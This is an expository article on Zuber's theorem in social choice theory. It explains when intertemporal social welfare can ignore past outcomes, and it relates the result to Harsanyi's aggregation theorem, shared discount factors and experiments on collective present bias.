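# Zuber's theorem on when social evaluation over time can ignore the past

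## The question Zuber asked and the conditions he imposed

Social choice theory studies how to rank outcomes for a group based on its members' preferences. Within this field, Zuber's theorem concerns outcomes that unfold over time. Suppose a planner has food to divide between two people today, and yesterday one of them ate well while the other went short. The planner has to decide whether yesterday's division should affect today's, or whether only the meals still to come should count.

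In *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), the economist Stéphane Zuber asked when a social ranking can disregard earlier outcomes, respect individual preferences, and never give the planner a reason to abandon her own plans. It can do all three only if each person's utility is a sum of separate terms, one per period, and social welfare is a weighted sum of those utilities.

Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper illustrates the problem. In Hayashi's (2015) version, from *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, Ant and Grasshopper each begin the summer with two units of food and can store whatever they do not eat. Ant eats one unit and saves the other, while Grasshopper eats both, so one unit remains when winter comes. In the ancient ending, Ant keeps it and Grasshopper starves. In Disney's ending, the ants take Grasshopper in, which Hayashi reads as an equal split. A planner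 who looks only ahead considers two hungry animals and one unit of food, while one who also looks back takes into account that Grasshopper has already eaten twice as much as Ant.

### People, dates and histories

The model is a table with one row for each person and one column for each date. Here is the fable with its ancient ending:

| | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 1 |
| Grasshopper | 2 | 0 |

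Person i gets xᵢₜ at date t, and the sequence of what they get over all dates is their row. Each person has preferences over their own possible rows, and a utility function Uᵢ gives higher numbers to the rows that person i prefers. The planner can change one person's row without changing anyone else's. Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, identify this freedom as a distinguishing feature of Zuber's setting. In some later work on the same problem, the whole group consumes a single common stream.

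At any date, the columns already filled in form a history, h, and the columns still to come form a future, c. The social welfare function assigns a number W(c; h) to the future c after the history h. A higher number means a better future, and only the order of these numbers matters.

"The past" therefore means only the earlier outcomes of the individuals in the table. Miyagishima (2023), in *Time-consistent fair social choice*, uses the same layout and has every person live through all the dates. Ignoring the past in this sense means ignoring what Ant and Grasshopper ate last summer. It does not follow, without further premises, that social evaluation can also ignore people who have died.

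### The conditions

The Pareto condition ties the social ranking to individual preferences. For any two complete tables x and y, judged from the first date:

if Uᵢ(x) ≥ Uᵢ(y) for every person i, and Uᵢ(x) > Uᵢ(y) for at least one, then W(x) > W(y).

If a new table keeps Ant's row the same and gives Grasshopper a row it prefers, society ranks the new table higher. This wording already excludes a dictator, because a ranking that followed only Ant's utility would count the two tables as equally good.

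History independence is the condition that lets a planner forget. For any two histories h and h′ of the same length:

W(c; h) ≥ W(c′; h) if and only if W(c; h′) ≥ W(c′; h′).

Suppose that after a summer in which Ant and Grasshopper each ate one unit of food, splitting the winter food equally is better than giving it all to Ant. Then the equal split is also better after a summer in which Grasshopper ate two units.

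Time consistency concerns plans. Let (a, c) stand for the column a followed by the future c, and (h, a) for the history h with the column a added at its end:

W(a, c; h) ≥ W(a, c′; h) if and only if W(c; h, a) ≥ W(c′; h, a).

The left side compares two plans that share a first step, and the right side compares what remains of them after that step. A time-consistent planner who decides in summer that Ant should eat its savings in winter still thinks so in winter. Hayashi applies the condition to Disney's ending, where the last unit is split in winter. To be time consistent, a planner who chooses that split must already have endorsed in summer a plan that gives Ant one unit and then a half, and Grasshopper two units and then a half. Hayashi argues that this plan is plainly unfair to Ant when judged from the summer.

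Time invariance requires the same ranking of futures at every date, provided that the planner counts time from the moment of judgment:

W(c; h) ≥ W(c′; h) if and only if W(c; h, a) ≥ W(c′; h, a).

Suppose that in 2030 a planner prefers a small bridge in 2031 to a large one in 2033. In 2031, the planner must then prefer a small bridge in 2032 to a large one in 2034.

Stationarity looks similar but involves only one date of judgment:

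W(a, c; h) ≥ W(a, c′; h) if and only if W(c; h) ≥ W(c′; h).

Stationarity requires that adding the same first period to the start of two streams leave their ranking unchanged. Millner and Heal (2018) illustrate this in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* with payments to a group. A planner who prefers 105 now to 160 one period later must also, judging today, prefer 105 after one period to 160 after two. The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the condition in 1960, and in 1964 he and his co-authors warned that it implies nothing about how people will rank the streams after a period has passed. Later economists have often used "stationary" and "time consistent" as synonyms.

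### How the conditions fit together

Time consistency, time invariance and stationarity each make two judgments agree, and between them they involve only three judgments.

| Condition | This judgment | agrees with this one |
|---|---|---|
| Time consistency | today, (a, c) against (a, c′) | tomorrow, after a, c against c′ |
| Time invariance | tomorrow, after a, c against c′ | today, c against c′ |
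| Stationarity | today, c against c′ | today, (a, c) against (a, c′) |

Any two of the conditions in the table imply the third. Suppose a social ranking is time consistent and time invariant. By time consistency, today's ranking of two plans matches tomorrow's ranking of what remains of them. By time invariance, tomorrow's ranking matches today's ranking of the same two futures if they began at once. Today's two rankings therefore match, which is what stationarity requires. The other two pairs work in the same way. The economist Yoram Halevy observed this in 2015 for single dated payments, and Millner and Heal extended it to whole streams.

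History independence is weaker than time invariance. Under time invariance, removing a history's columns one at a time, from the latest to the earliest, does not change the ranking of futures. Every history therefore yields the same ranking as at the first date, which makes the ranking history independent. History independence does not imply time invariance, as an example from Hayashi shows. Someone has a cake to eat over many days. On the first day, they want a double helping that day and equal helpings from the next day on. On every later day, they want equal helpings from that day on. What they have already eaten never affects their ranking, so it is history independent. It is also time consistent, because the first day's plan for day two onwards is what they will want on day two. But the first day's ranking differs from the later ones, so time invariance fails.

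Hayashi calls this eater's attitude absurd because anyone with a good reason to say "today is special" will have the same reason tomorrow. That seems right about cake, and it explains why people who accept history independence tend to want time invariance too, although the two conditions are separate and Zuber's first result requires only the weaker one.

That result combines history independence, time consistency and the Pareto condition. Any two of the three are easy to satisfy together. The fable illustrates this if Ant and Grasshopper each care only about their total food over the two seasons.

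Suppose first that the planner always favours whoever has the smaller total still to come, and looks at the larger total only to break ties. This rule satisfies the Pareto condition and history independence. In summer, when Ant gets one unit and Grasshopper two, she plans to give Ant the winter unit, since that brings both totals to two, while a split would leave Ant with one and a half. In winter she ignores the summer and compares half a unit each with one for Ant and none for Grasshopper, so she splits the unit, contrary to her plan. Miyagishima makes the general point that egalitarian rules that ignore history violate time consistency because the identity of the worst-off person changes over time.

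She could keep counting the summer's meals and compare lifetime totals at every date. She would then stick to her plan and satisfy the Pareto condition, but she would no longer be ignoring the past.

Or she could score each season by how much the worse-fed animal eats in it, and add up the scores. The summer's score doesn't depend on what happens in winter, so this ranking is history independent and time consistent. But it violates the Pareto condition. The table above scores 1 + 0 = 1, while a table in which both animals eat 0.8 units in each season scores 1.6 and ranks higher, even though both animals would get less food in total and would object.

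### Harsanyi's theorem

Zuber's result has a famous relative that concerns risk. To maximise expected utility is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest sum. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if every individual maximises expected utility, society does too, and the Pareto condition holds, then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, give or take a constant:

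W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

Bommier and Zuber (2009), in *The Pareto principle of optimal inequality*, describe this as the only way to aggregate preferences within the expected utility framework while respecting the Pareto condition. The result depends heavily on that framework, which Harsanyi assumed for both individuals and society. In a later note, Zuber tried to extend the theorem to a much wider class of attitudes to uncertainty. He found that aggregation is impossible unless everyone, including the social decision-maker, maximises expected utility and holds the same beliefs about probabilities.

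### Zuber's results

In *The aggregation of preferences* Zuber derived a weighted sum from conditions on time. If a social welfare function satisfies the Pareto condition, history independence and time consistency, then each individual's utility is additive and social welfare is a linear combination of these utilities. In symbols, after rescaling if necessary:

Uᵢ = Σₜ uᵢₜ(xᵢₜ) and W = Σᵢ aᵢUᵢ.

Additivity is a strong restriction on a person's preferences. It means that how much Ant would give up next year for more food the year after cannot depend on what Ant ate last year. Habits and a taste for variety both violate it. If people's preferences are not additive, no social ranking satisfies all three conditions, even though none of them is about habits and the Pareto condition only requires society to respect whatever preferences people have. Zuber derives the form of individual preferences,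 which Harsanyi assumed.

The reverse direction is easy to check. If welfare is a double sum over people and dates, the planner can drop the terms for past dates without changing how she ranks the futures still open to her, because those terms are the same in all of them. Showing that only such a sum meets the conditions takes a longer argument, which is in the next section.

Zuber's other result brings in stationarity. For the social ranking to be stationary as well, everyone must discount the future at one shared rate that never changes. A discount rate of 3 per cent a year corresponds to a discount factor of 1/1.03, or about 0.97, and with a common discount factor β the formula becomes

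W = Σₜ βᵗ Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ(xᵢₜ).

Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, restates this as an equivalence, in which social preferences that respect the Pareto condition are stationary if and only if individuals and society all have additive utilities with exponential discounting at one shared rate. Zuber reached the same conclusion in another 2011 paper, *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?*, where he started from the stationary welfare functions that macroeconomists generally use. In a model of people who live for several periods, he found that stationarity and the Pareto condition are compatible only if everyone's preferences are additive with one constant discount rate and the planner is a utilitarian, who must rank outcomes by the discounted sum of everyone's utilities.

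Some summaries conflate the two results, but the first does not require a common discount rate. If Ant's discount factor is 0.9 and Grasshopper's is 0.5, a weighted sum of their utilities, fixed at the first date, is still history independent and time consistent. It fails stationarity, and so it also fails time invariance. The dispute over people who discount at different rates starts from this failure.

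Zuber applied his results to choices with and without uncertainty. In Hayashi's summary, common beliefs replace the common discount rate under uncertainty: the Pareto condition, dynamic consistency and a social ranking that does not vary with the state of the world are compatible only if individuals and society maximise expected utility, everyone assigns the same probabilities, and aggregation is additive. Zuber concluded that individual preferences are unlikely to meet the conditions, and that the conditions severely restrict social preferences.

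This verdict's claim about individuals is a plausible empirical judgment. Habits are common enough to make additivity doubtful, and Hayashi and Lombardi cast doubt on a shared discount rate by citing several studies in which people's patience varies with their socioeconomic status. The claim about society follows from the formula. Once people's utilities are given, the planner can choose only how much weight each person gets, and she cannot change those weights in winter based on what each person ate in summer.

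## Why ignoring the past requires a weighted sum of additive utilities

The proof depends on separable groups of cells. A group is separable if the planner's ranking of what those cells might contain does not depend on what the other cells contain. With two people and two dates there are four cells:

| | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | a₁ | a₂ |
| Grasshopper | g₁ | g₂ |

Two older theorems about separable groups are enough to prove this case, though Zuber's own proof may be different. Mongin and Pivato use the same two theorems in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects* (2015) to prove a more general result about tables.

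### From overlapping groups to a sum

The Pareto condition makes each row separable. If only Ant's row changes, Grasshopper is equally well off, so the planner must prefer the new row whenever Ant does, whatever Grasshopper's row contains. Ties also require continuity, which means that a small enough change in the cells cannot reverse a strict ranking. If Ant is indifferent between two rows but the planner ranks one strictly higher, adding a crumb to the lower-ranked row makes Ant prefer it, so the planner must then prefer it too, however small the crumb. This contradicts continuity, so the planner cannot rank either row strictly higher when Ant is indifferent.

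History independence and time consistency make the winter column separable. If two possible winters, c and c′, could follow the same summer h, time consistency requires the planner's summer ranking of (h, c) and (h, c′) to match her winter ranking of c and c′. History independence requires that winter ranking to be the same after any other summer h′. Time consistency then implies that in summer she ranks (h′, c) and (h′, c′) the same way she ranks (h, c) and (h, c′).

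Ant's row, Grasshopper's row and the winter column are therefore each separable. In 1968 the economist W. M. Gorman proved a theorem about such groups, which Keeney's *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (1976) restates and extends to gambles. If two separable groups overlap and neither contains the other, then their union, their intersection and the part of each group outside the other are all separable. The set of cells that belong to exactly one of the two groups is also separable.

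Ant's row and the winter column overlap in a₂. The cells that belong to exactly one of them are a₁ and g₂, so Ant's summer and Grasshopper's winter form a separable group, although none of the three conditions covers that pair. This group overlaps Grasshopper's row in g₂, so a₁ and g₁, the summer column, are also separable. A few more steps of this kind show that every group of cells is separable.

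The planner can compare Ant's summer food, a₁, with Grasshopper's winter food, g₂, through Ant's winter food, a₂, which is in both Ant's row and the winter column. The rate at which she would trade a₁ for a₂ depends only on Ant's row, and her rate between a₂ and g₂ depends only on the winter column. Multiplying the two gives her rate between a₁ and g₂. If the ranking is smooth enough for such rates to exist, their product cannot vary with a₂. Otherwise, she could make a series of swaps, each leaving the table exactly as good as before, and end up with a better table than she started with.

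The other theorem is Gérard Debreu's. If a ranking is continuous, at least three cells matter and every group of cells is separable, then a sum with one term per cell represents the ranking:

W = f₁(a₁) + f₂(a₂) + k₁(g₁) + k₂(g₂).

With Grasshopper's row fixed, W changes only through f₁(a₁) + f₂(a₂). By the Pareto condition, this sum ranks Ant's rows exactly as Ant does, so Ant's utility is additive, after rescaling if necessary. Any other additive utility for Ant differs from this one only by a constant and a scale factor, and the scale factor is Ant's weight in social welfare. The same holds for Grasshopper, so W is a weighted sum of their additive utilities. With more dates, the outcomes from any given date onwards form a separable group, and each such group overlaps every row in the same way.

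Besides continuity, the proof requires that every cell matter, meaning that a change in one cell alone can always make the table better or worse. If Ant gets no benefit from winter food, the value of the winter column depends only on Grasshopper's cell, which does not overlap with anything Ant cares about. A planner can then add Ant's summer utility to any utility of Grasshopper's that rises with food, including one shaped by habit, and still satisfy all three conditions. The proof needs this assumption for the step that uses differences between overlapping groups. *Closure Properties of Independence Concepts for Continuous Utilities* shows that without it, unions of such groups stay separable but differences may not. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which Gorman's theorem fails because the overlapping groups are separable only in a weaker sense.

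Gorman and Debreu also assumed that every combination of cell contents is possible. This assumption doesn't fit well over time, because how much use people can get from a durable good next year depends on how hard they use it now. Mongin and Pivato proved that the sum still follows under many such constraints. They constructed it first for small regions of possible tables and then joined the regions together.

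### Which utility the planner has to add up

Suppose two people each have the utility U = c₁ + c₂ + c₁c₂, where c₁ is past consumption and c₂ is present consumption. Option P gives person 1 one unit now, and option Q gives person 2 two units. The table compares the options after two different pasts, with person 1's past consumption listed first.

| Past | Sum of U, option P | Sum of U, option Q | Sum of log(1 + U), option P | Sum of log(1 + U), option Q |
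|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 7 + 0 = 7 | 3 + 2 = 5 | log 8 | log 12 |
| (0, 3) | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 11 = 11 | log 8 | log 12 |

A planner who adds up U picks P after the first past and Q after the second. The product c₁c₂ makes a unit of present consumption add more to U for someone who consumed more before, so the planner cannot ignore the past.

But 1 + U equals (1 + c₁)(1 + c₂), and therefore

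log(1 + U) = log(1 + c₁) + log(1 + c₂).

log(1 + U) rises whenever U does, so it ranks each person's options exactly as U does, and it is additive. If a planner adds up log(1 + U), the past terms are the same under both options, so she compares only log 2 for P with log 3 for Q and picks Q after any past. Utilities that seem to depend on the past can therefore still satisfy Zuber's conditions, provided that some rescaling makes them additive and the planner adds up the rescaled utilities.

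### Why everyone must share a discount factor

So far, the terms for summer and winter can be different functions. Stationarity limits how they can differ. Mongin and Pivato's version for a finite number of dates requires the planner to rank sequences that fill all dates but the last in the same way as sequences that fill all dates but the first. With two dates, she must rank possible columns the same way in summer as in winter, so the sums f₁(a) + k₁(g) and f₂(a) + k₂(g) represent the same ranking.

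Two such sums can differ only by constants and by one scale factor, β, that applies to every term. Then f₂ is β times f₁ and k₂ is β times k₁, apart from constants, so Ant and Grasshopper discount winter by the same factor. With a third date there is another pair of sums, and by the same argument the factor from the second date to the third is also β. To ensure that β is below 1, Mongin and Pivato add an impatience condition, under which moving the better of two neighbouring columns to the earlier date improves the table.

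The earlier pair of discount factors, 0.9 for Ant and 0.5 for Grasshopper, fails because it makes the planner's ranking of columns depend on the date, so the ranking is not stationary. If the two have equal weights in summer and the planner can then raise Ant's utility by 1 or Grasshopper's by 1.5, she favours Grasshopper. For the same choice in winter, she compares 0.9 for Ant with 0.75 for Grasshopper and favours Ant. Mongin and Pivato regard the requirement of a common discount factor as closer to an impossibility than to a demanding but workable restriction.

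### From dates to states of the world

The columns can also stand for possible states of the world, such as rain and sun, only one of which will occur. Ignoring the past then corresponds to ignoring the states that did not occur. Once it is raining, the planner ranks what the animals might receive in the rain without considering what they would have received in the sun.

Most of the proof carries over. The Pareto condition, applied before anyone knows the weather, makes each row separable. Time consistency and indifference to what did not occur make each column separable. Because the rows and columns overlap, social welfare is a sum with one term for each animal in each state. If the planner also ranks columns the same way whatever the weather, which is the counterpart of stationarity, every animal's term for sun must be the same multiple of its term for rain. The factors for the two states,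 rescaled to add up to 1, work as probabilities. Both animals then maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, which are the counterpart of the common discount rate in *The aggregation of preferences*.

Mongin and Pivato reached this conclusion from weak assumptions about individuals. They required only that if a prospect is better for someone in every state, it is also better for that person overall. Most rivals of expected utility theory satisfy this condition.

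The result excludes cases like the following, in which two animals disagree about the weather. Suppose Ant thinks rain is 80 per cent likely, and Grasshopper thinks the same of sun. There will be two units of food in either weather, and each animal cares only about its expected amount. An equal split gives each animal one unit. If they bet, with Ant taking everything in rain and Grasshopper taking everything in sun, each expects 1.6 units, so the Pareto condition requires the planner to favour the bet. But suppose she thinks an equal split is better than letting either animal take everything, whatever the weather. Then she must favour the split, because it is better in both rain and sun. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) calls a related problem "spurious unanimity", in which people with opposite beliefs and tastes agree on a decision for conflicting reasons.

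Mongin and Pivato note that common beliefs are rather unlikely if people's probabilities are purely personal starting points, formed without any outside information. Agreement is easier to expect if the probabilities already reflect outside information. A planner can also accommodate people with different beliefs by giving up the requirement to rank columns the same way in every state.

### Harsanyi's theorem compared

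Harsanyi assumed expected utility, whereas the uncertainty version of Zuber's result derives it. Mongin and Pivato describe their theorem as apparently the strongest existing form of Harsanyi's. They think it supports the weighted sum with better assumptions but also shows a limitation of the argument, which is that it requires expected utility.

Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, found a short route to part of this conclusion. Suppose the planner ranks the outcome u above v for some group of people when everyone else gets w, but ranks v above u when everyone else gets w′. Consider three prospects with two equally likely states:

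| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | u, w | u, w′ |
| B | v, w | u, w′ |
| C | u, w | v, w′ |

A differs from B only in state 1, where A is better. C differs from A only in state 2, where C is better, so C must be better than B. Yet each person faces the same chances in B and C: those in the group get their part of u or of v with equal probability, and the rest get their part of w or of w′. A planner who cares only about each person's chances must be indifferent between B and C. This contradicts C being better, so her ranking for the group cannot depend on what the others get. With further technical conditions, Gustafsson and colleagues derive both expected utility and a sum over people.

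Harsanyi's conditions and Zuber's conditions on time can also conflict. Suppose the two people with U = c₁ + c₂ + c₁c₂ judge gambles by the expected value of U. Harsanyi's theorem requires the planner to use a weighted sum of their utilities. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and past consumption is h₁ and h₂, option P adds w₁(1 + h₁) to the sum and option Q adds 2w₂(1 + h₂). For any positive weights, which option adds more depends on past consumption. The planner can meet both sets of conditions only if the utilities that describe people's attitudes to risk are additive over time.

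The same example shows why a weighted sum does not by itself establish utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. If log(1 + U) measures a person's well-being, then adding it up is utilitarian. If U measures well-being, adding up log(1 + U) gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off, because log(1 + U) rises more slowly as U grows. The planner's ranking is the same in both cases. Zuber's conditions determine which function she must add up, but not what it measures.

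Amartya Sen raised a related objection to Harsanyi. Mongin (1994) reports that Sen wanted a derivation that defines individual utilities independently and keeps the weights fixed as those utilities vary. Equal treatment also needs its own argument, since Gustafsson and colleagues obtain a different function for each person unless they add an impartiality condition. Harsanyi saw his theorem as a key argument for utilitarianism, but Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) note that many commentators have taken it as a negative result that limits how much priority a planner can give to the worst-off.

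### The mother and the coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's planner has no reason to give people equal chances. The economist Mark Machina later illustrated this objection with an example, which Hayashi retells. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. Giving the treat to either child is equally good, but she thinks tossing a coin is better. A planner who maximises expected utility cannot prefer the coin toss. If giving the treat to either child has a value of 1, a fair toss has the value ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and so would a toss with any other odds.

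The mother tosses the coin, and Benjamin loses. He then points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, telling him he has had his chance. Machina sides with her. Hayashi calculates that if she agreed, and Benjamin's demand were part of the plan from the start, Abigail would win with probability 1/4 and Benjamin with 3/4.

In this debate, a consequentialist is someone who holds that a decision should depend only on what can still happen. On that view, Benjamin's argument shows a fault in the mother's preference. After the toss, there are still two children and one treat, so if a toss was better than handing over the treat before, it is better now and will be better after every further toss. A mother who is indifferent between tossing and not tossing doesn't face this problem.

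She can escape it only by taking the lost toss into account. Hayashi thinks she may do so, but that her later judgments must then satisfy some other constraint. Anyone can be time consistent by keeping their first ranking at every later date, but an earlier decision is a poor reason to let Grasshopper starve.

The consequentialist reply is weaker when the columns are dates, because Grasshopper did eat the summer food, whereas Benjamin's win never happened. A planner can ignore outcomes that did not occur and still count past meals, so defending Harsanyi against Diamond is not enough to justify history independence.

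### Inequality and other attitudes to uncertainty

Diamond's objection concerns chances, but a similar one concerns outcomes. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an even chance of getting 1 rather than 0. A single coin toss could give both the same outcome, or it could make one win and the other lose. Each person's prospects are the same either way, so a planner who cares only about those prospects must be indifferent. An egalitarian may prefer the toss that keeps Ann and Bob equal. Gustafsson and colleagues credit this example to the economist Roger Myerson and acknowledge that their result for a fixed population implies this indifference, which is controversial.

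Bommier and Zuber asked how much planners can still disagree about inequality if they satisfy the Pareto condition, are time consistent and ignore what did not occur. In a society of two people, if one such planner is at least as averse to inequality as another, both must have the same ranking after the first period.

The proof uses uncertainty to change who is better off. Suppose the more averse planner prefers option x to option y, and x is worse for person 1 and better for person 2. Consider two gambles that give x and y respectively in one state, and in every other state give person 2 so much that person 2 is ahead overall. The gamble with x is more unequal, because it is worse for the person who is behind and better for the person who is ahead. By time consistency, the more averse planner still prefers it. The other planner minds inequality no more than she does, so he must also prefer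 it, and therefore prefer x to y. If x is instead better for person 1, the same argument works with person 1 ahead.

The result requires some uncertainty and the possibility of reversing who is better off. Without uncertainty, two planners who respect the Pareto condition can differ in how averse they are to inequality. Bommier and Zuber conclude that anyone who keeps time consistency and consequentialism must either ignore such differences or override some of the choices people make about their own futures.

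Zuber's 2015 note also proves that a planner cannot respect people's preferences under many of the models economists have proposed for violations of expected utility. Such violations are common; many people avoid gambles with unknown odds, for example. The proof assumes that the planner's own preferences belong to the same broad class, and that tastes differ enough for each person to prefer some option to another when everyone else is indifferent between the two.

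Economists have tried weakening the Pareto condition, for instance by applying it only when people share beliefs. Zuber considers this promising but notes that it generally still leads to weighted sums, so the objections about fairness remain. A planner could instead drop the requirement that a prospect that is better in every state is better overall. She could then prefer a coin toss, as Diamond wanted, but she would have to deal with time consistency, as the mother does when Benjamin asks for another toss.

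## People who discount the future at different rates

Suppose A has a discount factor of 0.9, B has one of 0.5, and a planner gives them equal weight. A good will arrive at date 2, when it will be worth 1 to A or 2 to B. At date 0 the planner discounts both values over two periods, which gives 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 for A and 0.5² × 2 = 0.50 for B, so she plans to give the good to A. If she keeps weighing them equally, she changes her plan at date 1, when the discounted values are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for A and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for B. At date 2 she compares the undiscounted values, 1 and 2, and gives the good to B.

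Nobody's tastes have changed in the meantime, and A and B each rank their own futures consistently. The planner reverses her plan because B's impatience lowers the value of giving B the good while it is still some time away, but not once it is available.

### When everyone shares one stream

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, found similar reversals in groups whose members share a single stream of consumption, such as a household with a joint budget. In their example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience one of 0.8, and they choose the option with the higher sum of their discounted utilities. If they can each have 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow, the totals are 20 and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they wait for the 15.

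Economists call this pattern present bias. It happens because the weight on the impatient member's utility shrinks faster with delay, so comparisons between distant dates depend more and more on the patient member. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's average discount factor for utility t periods away is 1/(1 + t). This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe present bias in individuals.

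Jackson and Yariv then proved that the problem also arises when utilities are combined in ways other than addition. If members' discount factors differ, a sufficiently smooth collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences and is "time consistent" must follow the preferences of a single member. Their definition of time consistency is stronger than the one used so far, because it combines stationarity with time invariance.

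The core of their proof is a change spread over three periods. Suppose the planner compromises between A and B with a discount factor of 0.7. She considers a change that raises everyone's utility by 48 now, lowers it by 140 in the next period and raises it by 100 in the period after that. To someone with discount factor β, the change is worth

48 − 140β + 100β² = 100(β − 0.7)² − 1.

This is 3 for both A and B but −1 for the planner, so she rejects a change they both want. The same construction works whenever the planner's discount factor is strictly between 0.5 and 0.9. If it is below 0.5 or above 0.9, two periods are enough, because A and B are then both more patient than the planner or both less patient. If her discount factor equals A's, a longer construction shows that she must share A's ranking entirely.

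Majority voting fails in a different way, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three voters have discount factors of 0, ½ and 1, and they choose between no change, change A of (+1, −6, +6) over three periods, and change B of (+2, −6, +3). The first and third voters prefer A to no change, the first and second prefer B to A, and the second and third prefer no change to B.

The conflict disappears when each option is a single reward at a known date, the setting that Christopher Chambers, Federico Echenique and Alan Miller considered in *Decreasing Impatience* (2021). In that setting, a geometric mean of individual discount factors, about 0.67 for A and B with equal weights, satisfies both the Pareto condition and time consistency. But *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) shows that the conflict returns when the date is uncertain. A planner who maximises expected discounted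 utility and respects unanimity must again adopt one individual's preferences.

In Zuber's setting, each person has their own stream, and the planner must discount A's stream as A does and B's as B does. No stationary ranking can do both, so the conflict appears without a three-period construction. Zuber's Pareto condition also excludes the dictator that Jackson and Yariv's unanimity condition permits, so the planner has no acceptable ranking.

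Jackson and Yariv note that their theorem implies a version of Zuber's, since a shared stream is a special case of his tables in which every row is the same. Zuber's theorem does not imply theirs, because when everyone consumes the same thing, one person's consumption cannot change without changing everyone else's.

### Planners in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment with 60 subjects in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each subject made 38 choices as a planner for a group of three. To control the group members' patience, the experimenters assigned them discount factors and calculated what each stream was worth to each member. The planner chose between the resulting sets of payoffs. Her choice determined another subject's pay but never her own.

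In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, while the third received 80 whatever the planner chose. The first choice was between 105 now and 160 one period later. The second was the same, with both amounts delayed by one period.

| Choice | Payoffs from the earlier amount | Payoffs from the later amount |
|---|---|---|
| 105 now or 160 after one period | 105, 105, 80 | 32, 144, 80 |
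| 105 after one period or 160 after two | 21, 95, 80 | 6, 130, 80 |

A planner who adds up the payoffs takes the earlier amount in the first choice, where it gives a total of 290 rather than 256, and the later amount in the second, where it gives 216 rather than 196. More than a third of the subjects chose this way. Over all the choices testing for such reversals, 75 per cent of subjects were present-biased and only one subject was consistent. Jackson and Yariv (2014) report in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* that roughly a third of subjects acted as pure utilitarians, and that the rest also cared to varying degrees about how equal the payoffs were.

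Millner and Heal accept the data but dispute the conclusion that the planners were time inconsistent. To test time consistency, an experimenter must let the first period pass, hand out what the planner chose for it, and then ask her to choose again. No subject faced such a choice. The results are strong evidence against stationarity, but a planner who takes account of both patient and impatient people has good reason to violate it.

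Millner and Heal reinterpret a 2014 study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues in the same way. The study firmly rejected a model in which household members share one discount factor and have constant weights, but found considerable support for one in which members' weights change over time. Adams and colleagues took this as evidence that differences in patience make households inconsistent. Millner and Heal think it suggests that households can be consistent when they let the weights change.

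### Weights that change with the date

The planner can avoid the reversal over A and B's good if she updates their weights. Viewed from date 0, a unit of A's utility at date 2 counts for A's initial weight times 0.9². At date 2 the discounting has disappeared, so she has to put it into the weight to keep the same trade-off between A and B. Millner and Heal proved that a planner who adds up the utilities of people with different discount factors is time consistent if and only if person i's weight at date t is

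aᵢ(t) = aᵢβᵢᵗ / Σⱼ aⱼβⱼᵗ,

where aᵢ is the initial weight and βᵢ is the discount factor. The denominator only makes the weights add up to 1. With equal initial weights, A's weight at date 2 is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.25), or about 0.76, and B's is about 0.24. Giving the good to A now counts for 0.76 and giving it to B for about 0.47, so the planner keeps to her plan.

These weights depend on the date but not on what anyone has consumed, so they meet all three conditions of Zuber's first result. The planner gives up only time invariance and therefore stationarity.

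Millner and Heal defend this choice with an example about twins, Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient. The twins inherit a fortune, and a planner divides it equally between them. Ten years later, Ada has spent much of her share on a wild life, while Bertha has saved. A time-invariant planner treats the sisters as having equal claims to what remains, so she gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. A time-consistent planner leaves the savings with Bertha. Millner and Heal expect most people to side with the time-consistent planner, because Ada should take responsibility for her past excesses.

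But the formula does not capture that reason. If burglars had taken the same amount from Ada instead, the planner would use the same weights and divide what remained in the same way as after Ada's extravagant decade. The planner's rule gives the intuitively right answer when people consume according to plan, but it cannot distinguish extravagance from bad luck because it ignores the past.

Everyone's weight also shrinks towards zero, except that of the most patient person. B's weight falls from one half to about 0.3 per cent by date 10. With more realistic discount factors, this happens more slowly. If two people with factors of 0.97 and 0.95 start with equal weights, the less patient person's weight falls to about 26 per cent after 50 years and 11 per cent after 100.

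One could reply that B is getting what B wanted, since at date 0 B would gladly give up a lot of later consumption for a little more early on, and a planner who follows the formula gives B more of the early goods. This reply is fair when each person has their own stream and B did receive those goods. It is weaker when they share one stream, because nobody can then give B a larger share early and A a larger share later. Alcalá objected to Jackson and Yariv on similar grounds, arguing that by assuming constant weights and a common stream they removed the main means of resolving such conflicts.

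The choice of date 0 is harder to defend. If the planner had started with equal weights ten dates earlier, B's weight would already be 0.3 per cent today. An inheritance provides a natural starting date, as Millner and Heal point out, but a state that has existed for centuries does not.

The initial weights also need a justification. In *Two time-consistent Paretian solutions to the intertemporal resource allocation problem*, Sprumont (2025) derived them for people with separate streams and different discount factors. He required the social ranking to respect unanimity, treat people and options impartially, and rank constant streams without regard to anyone's discount factor. Together with time consistency, these conditions mean that the planner must first rescale each person's lifetime utility so that it has the same range for everyone. If she must also ignore history, she must add the rescaled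 utilities.

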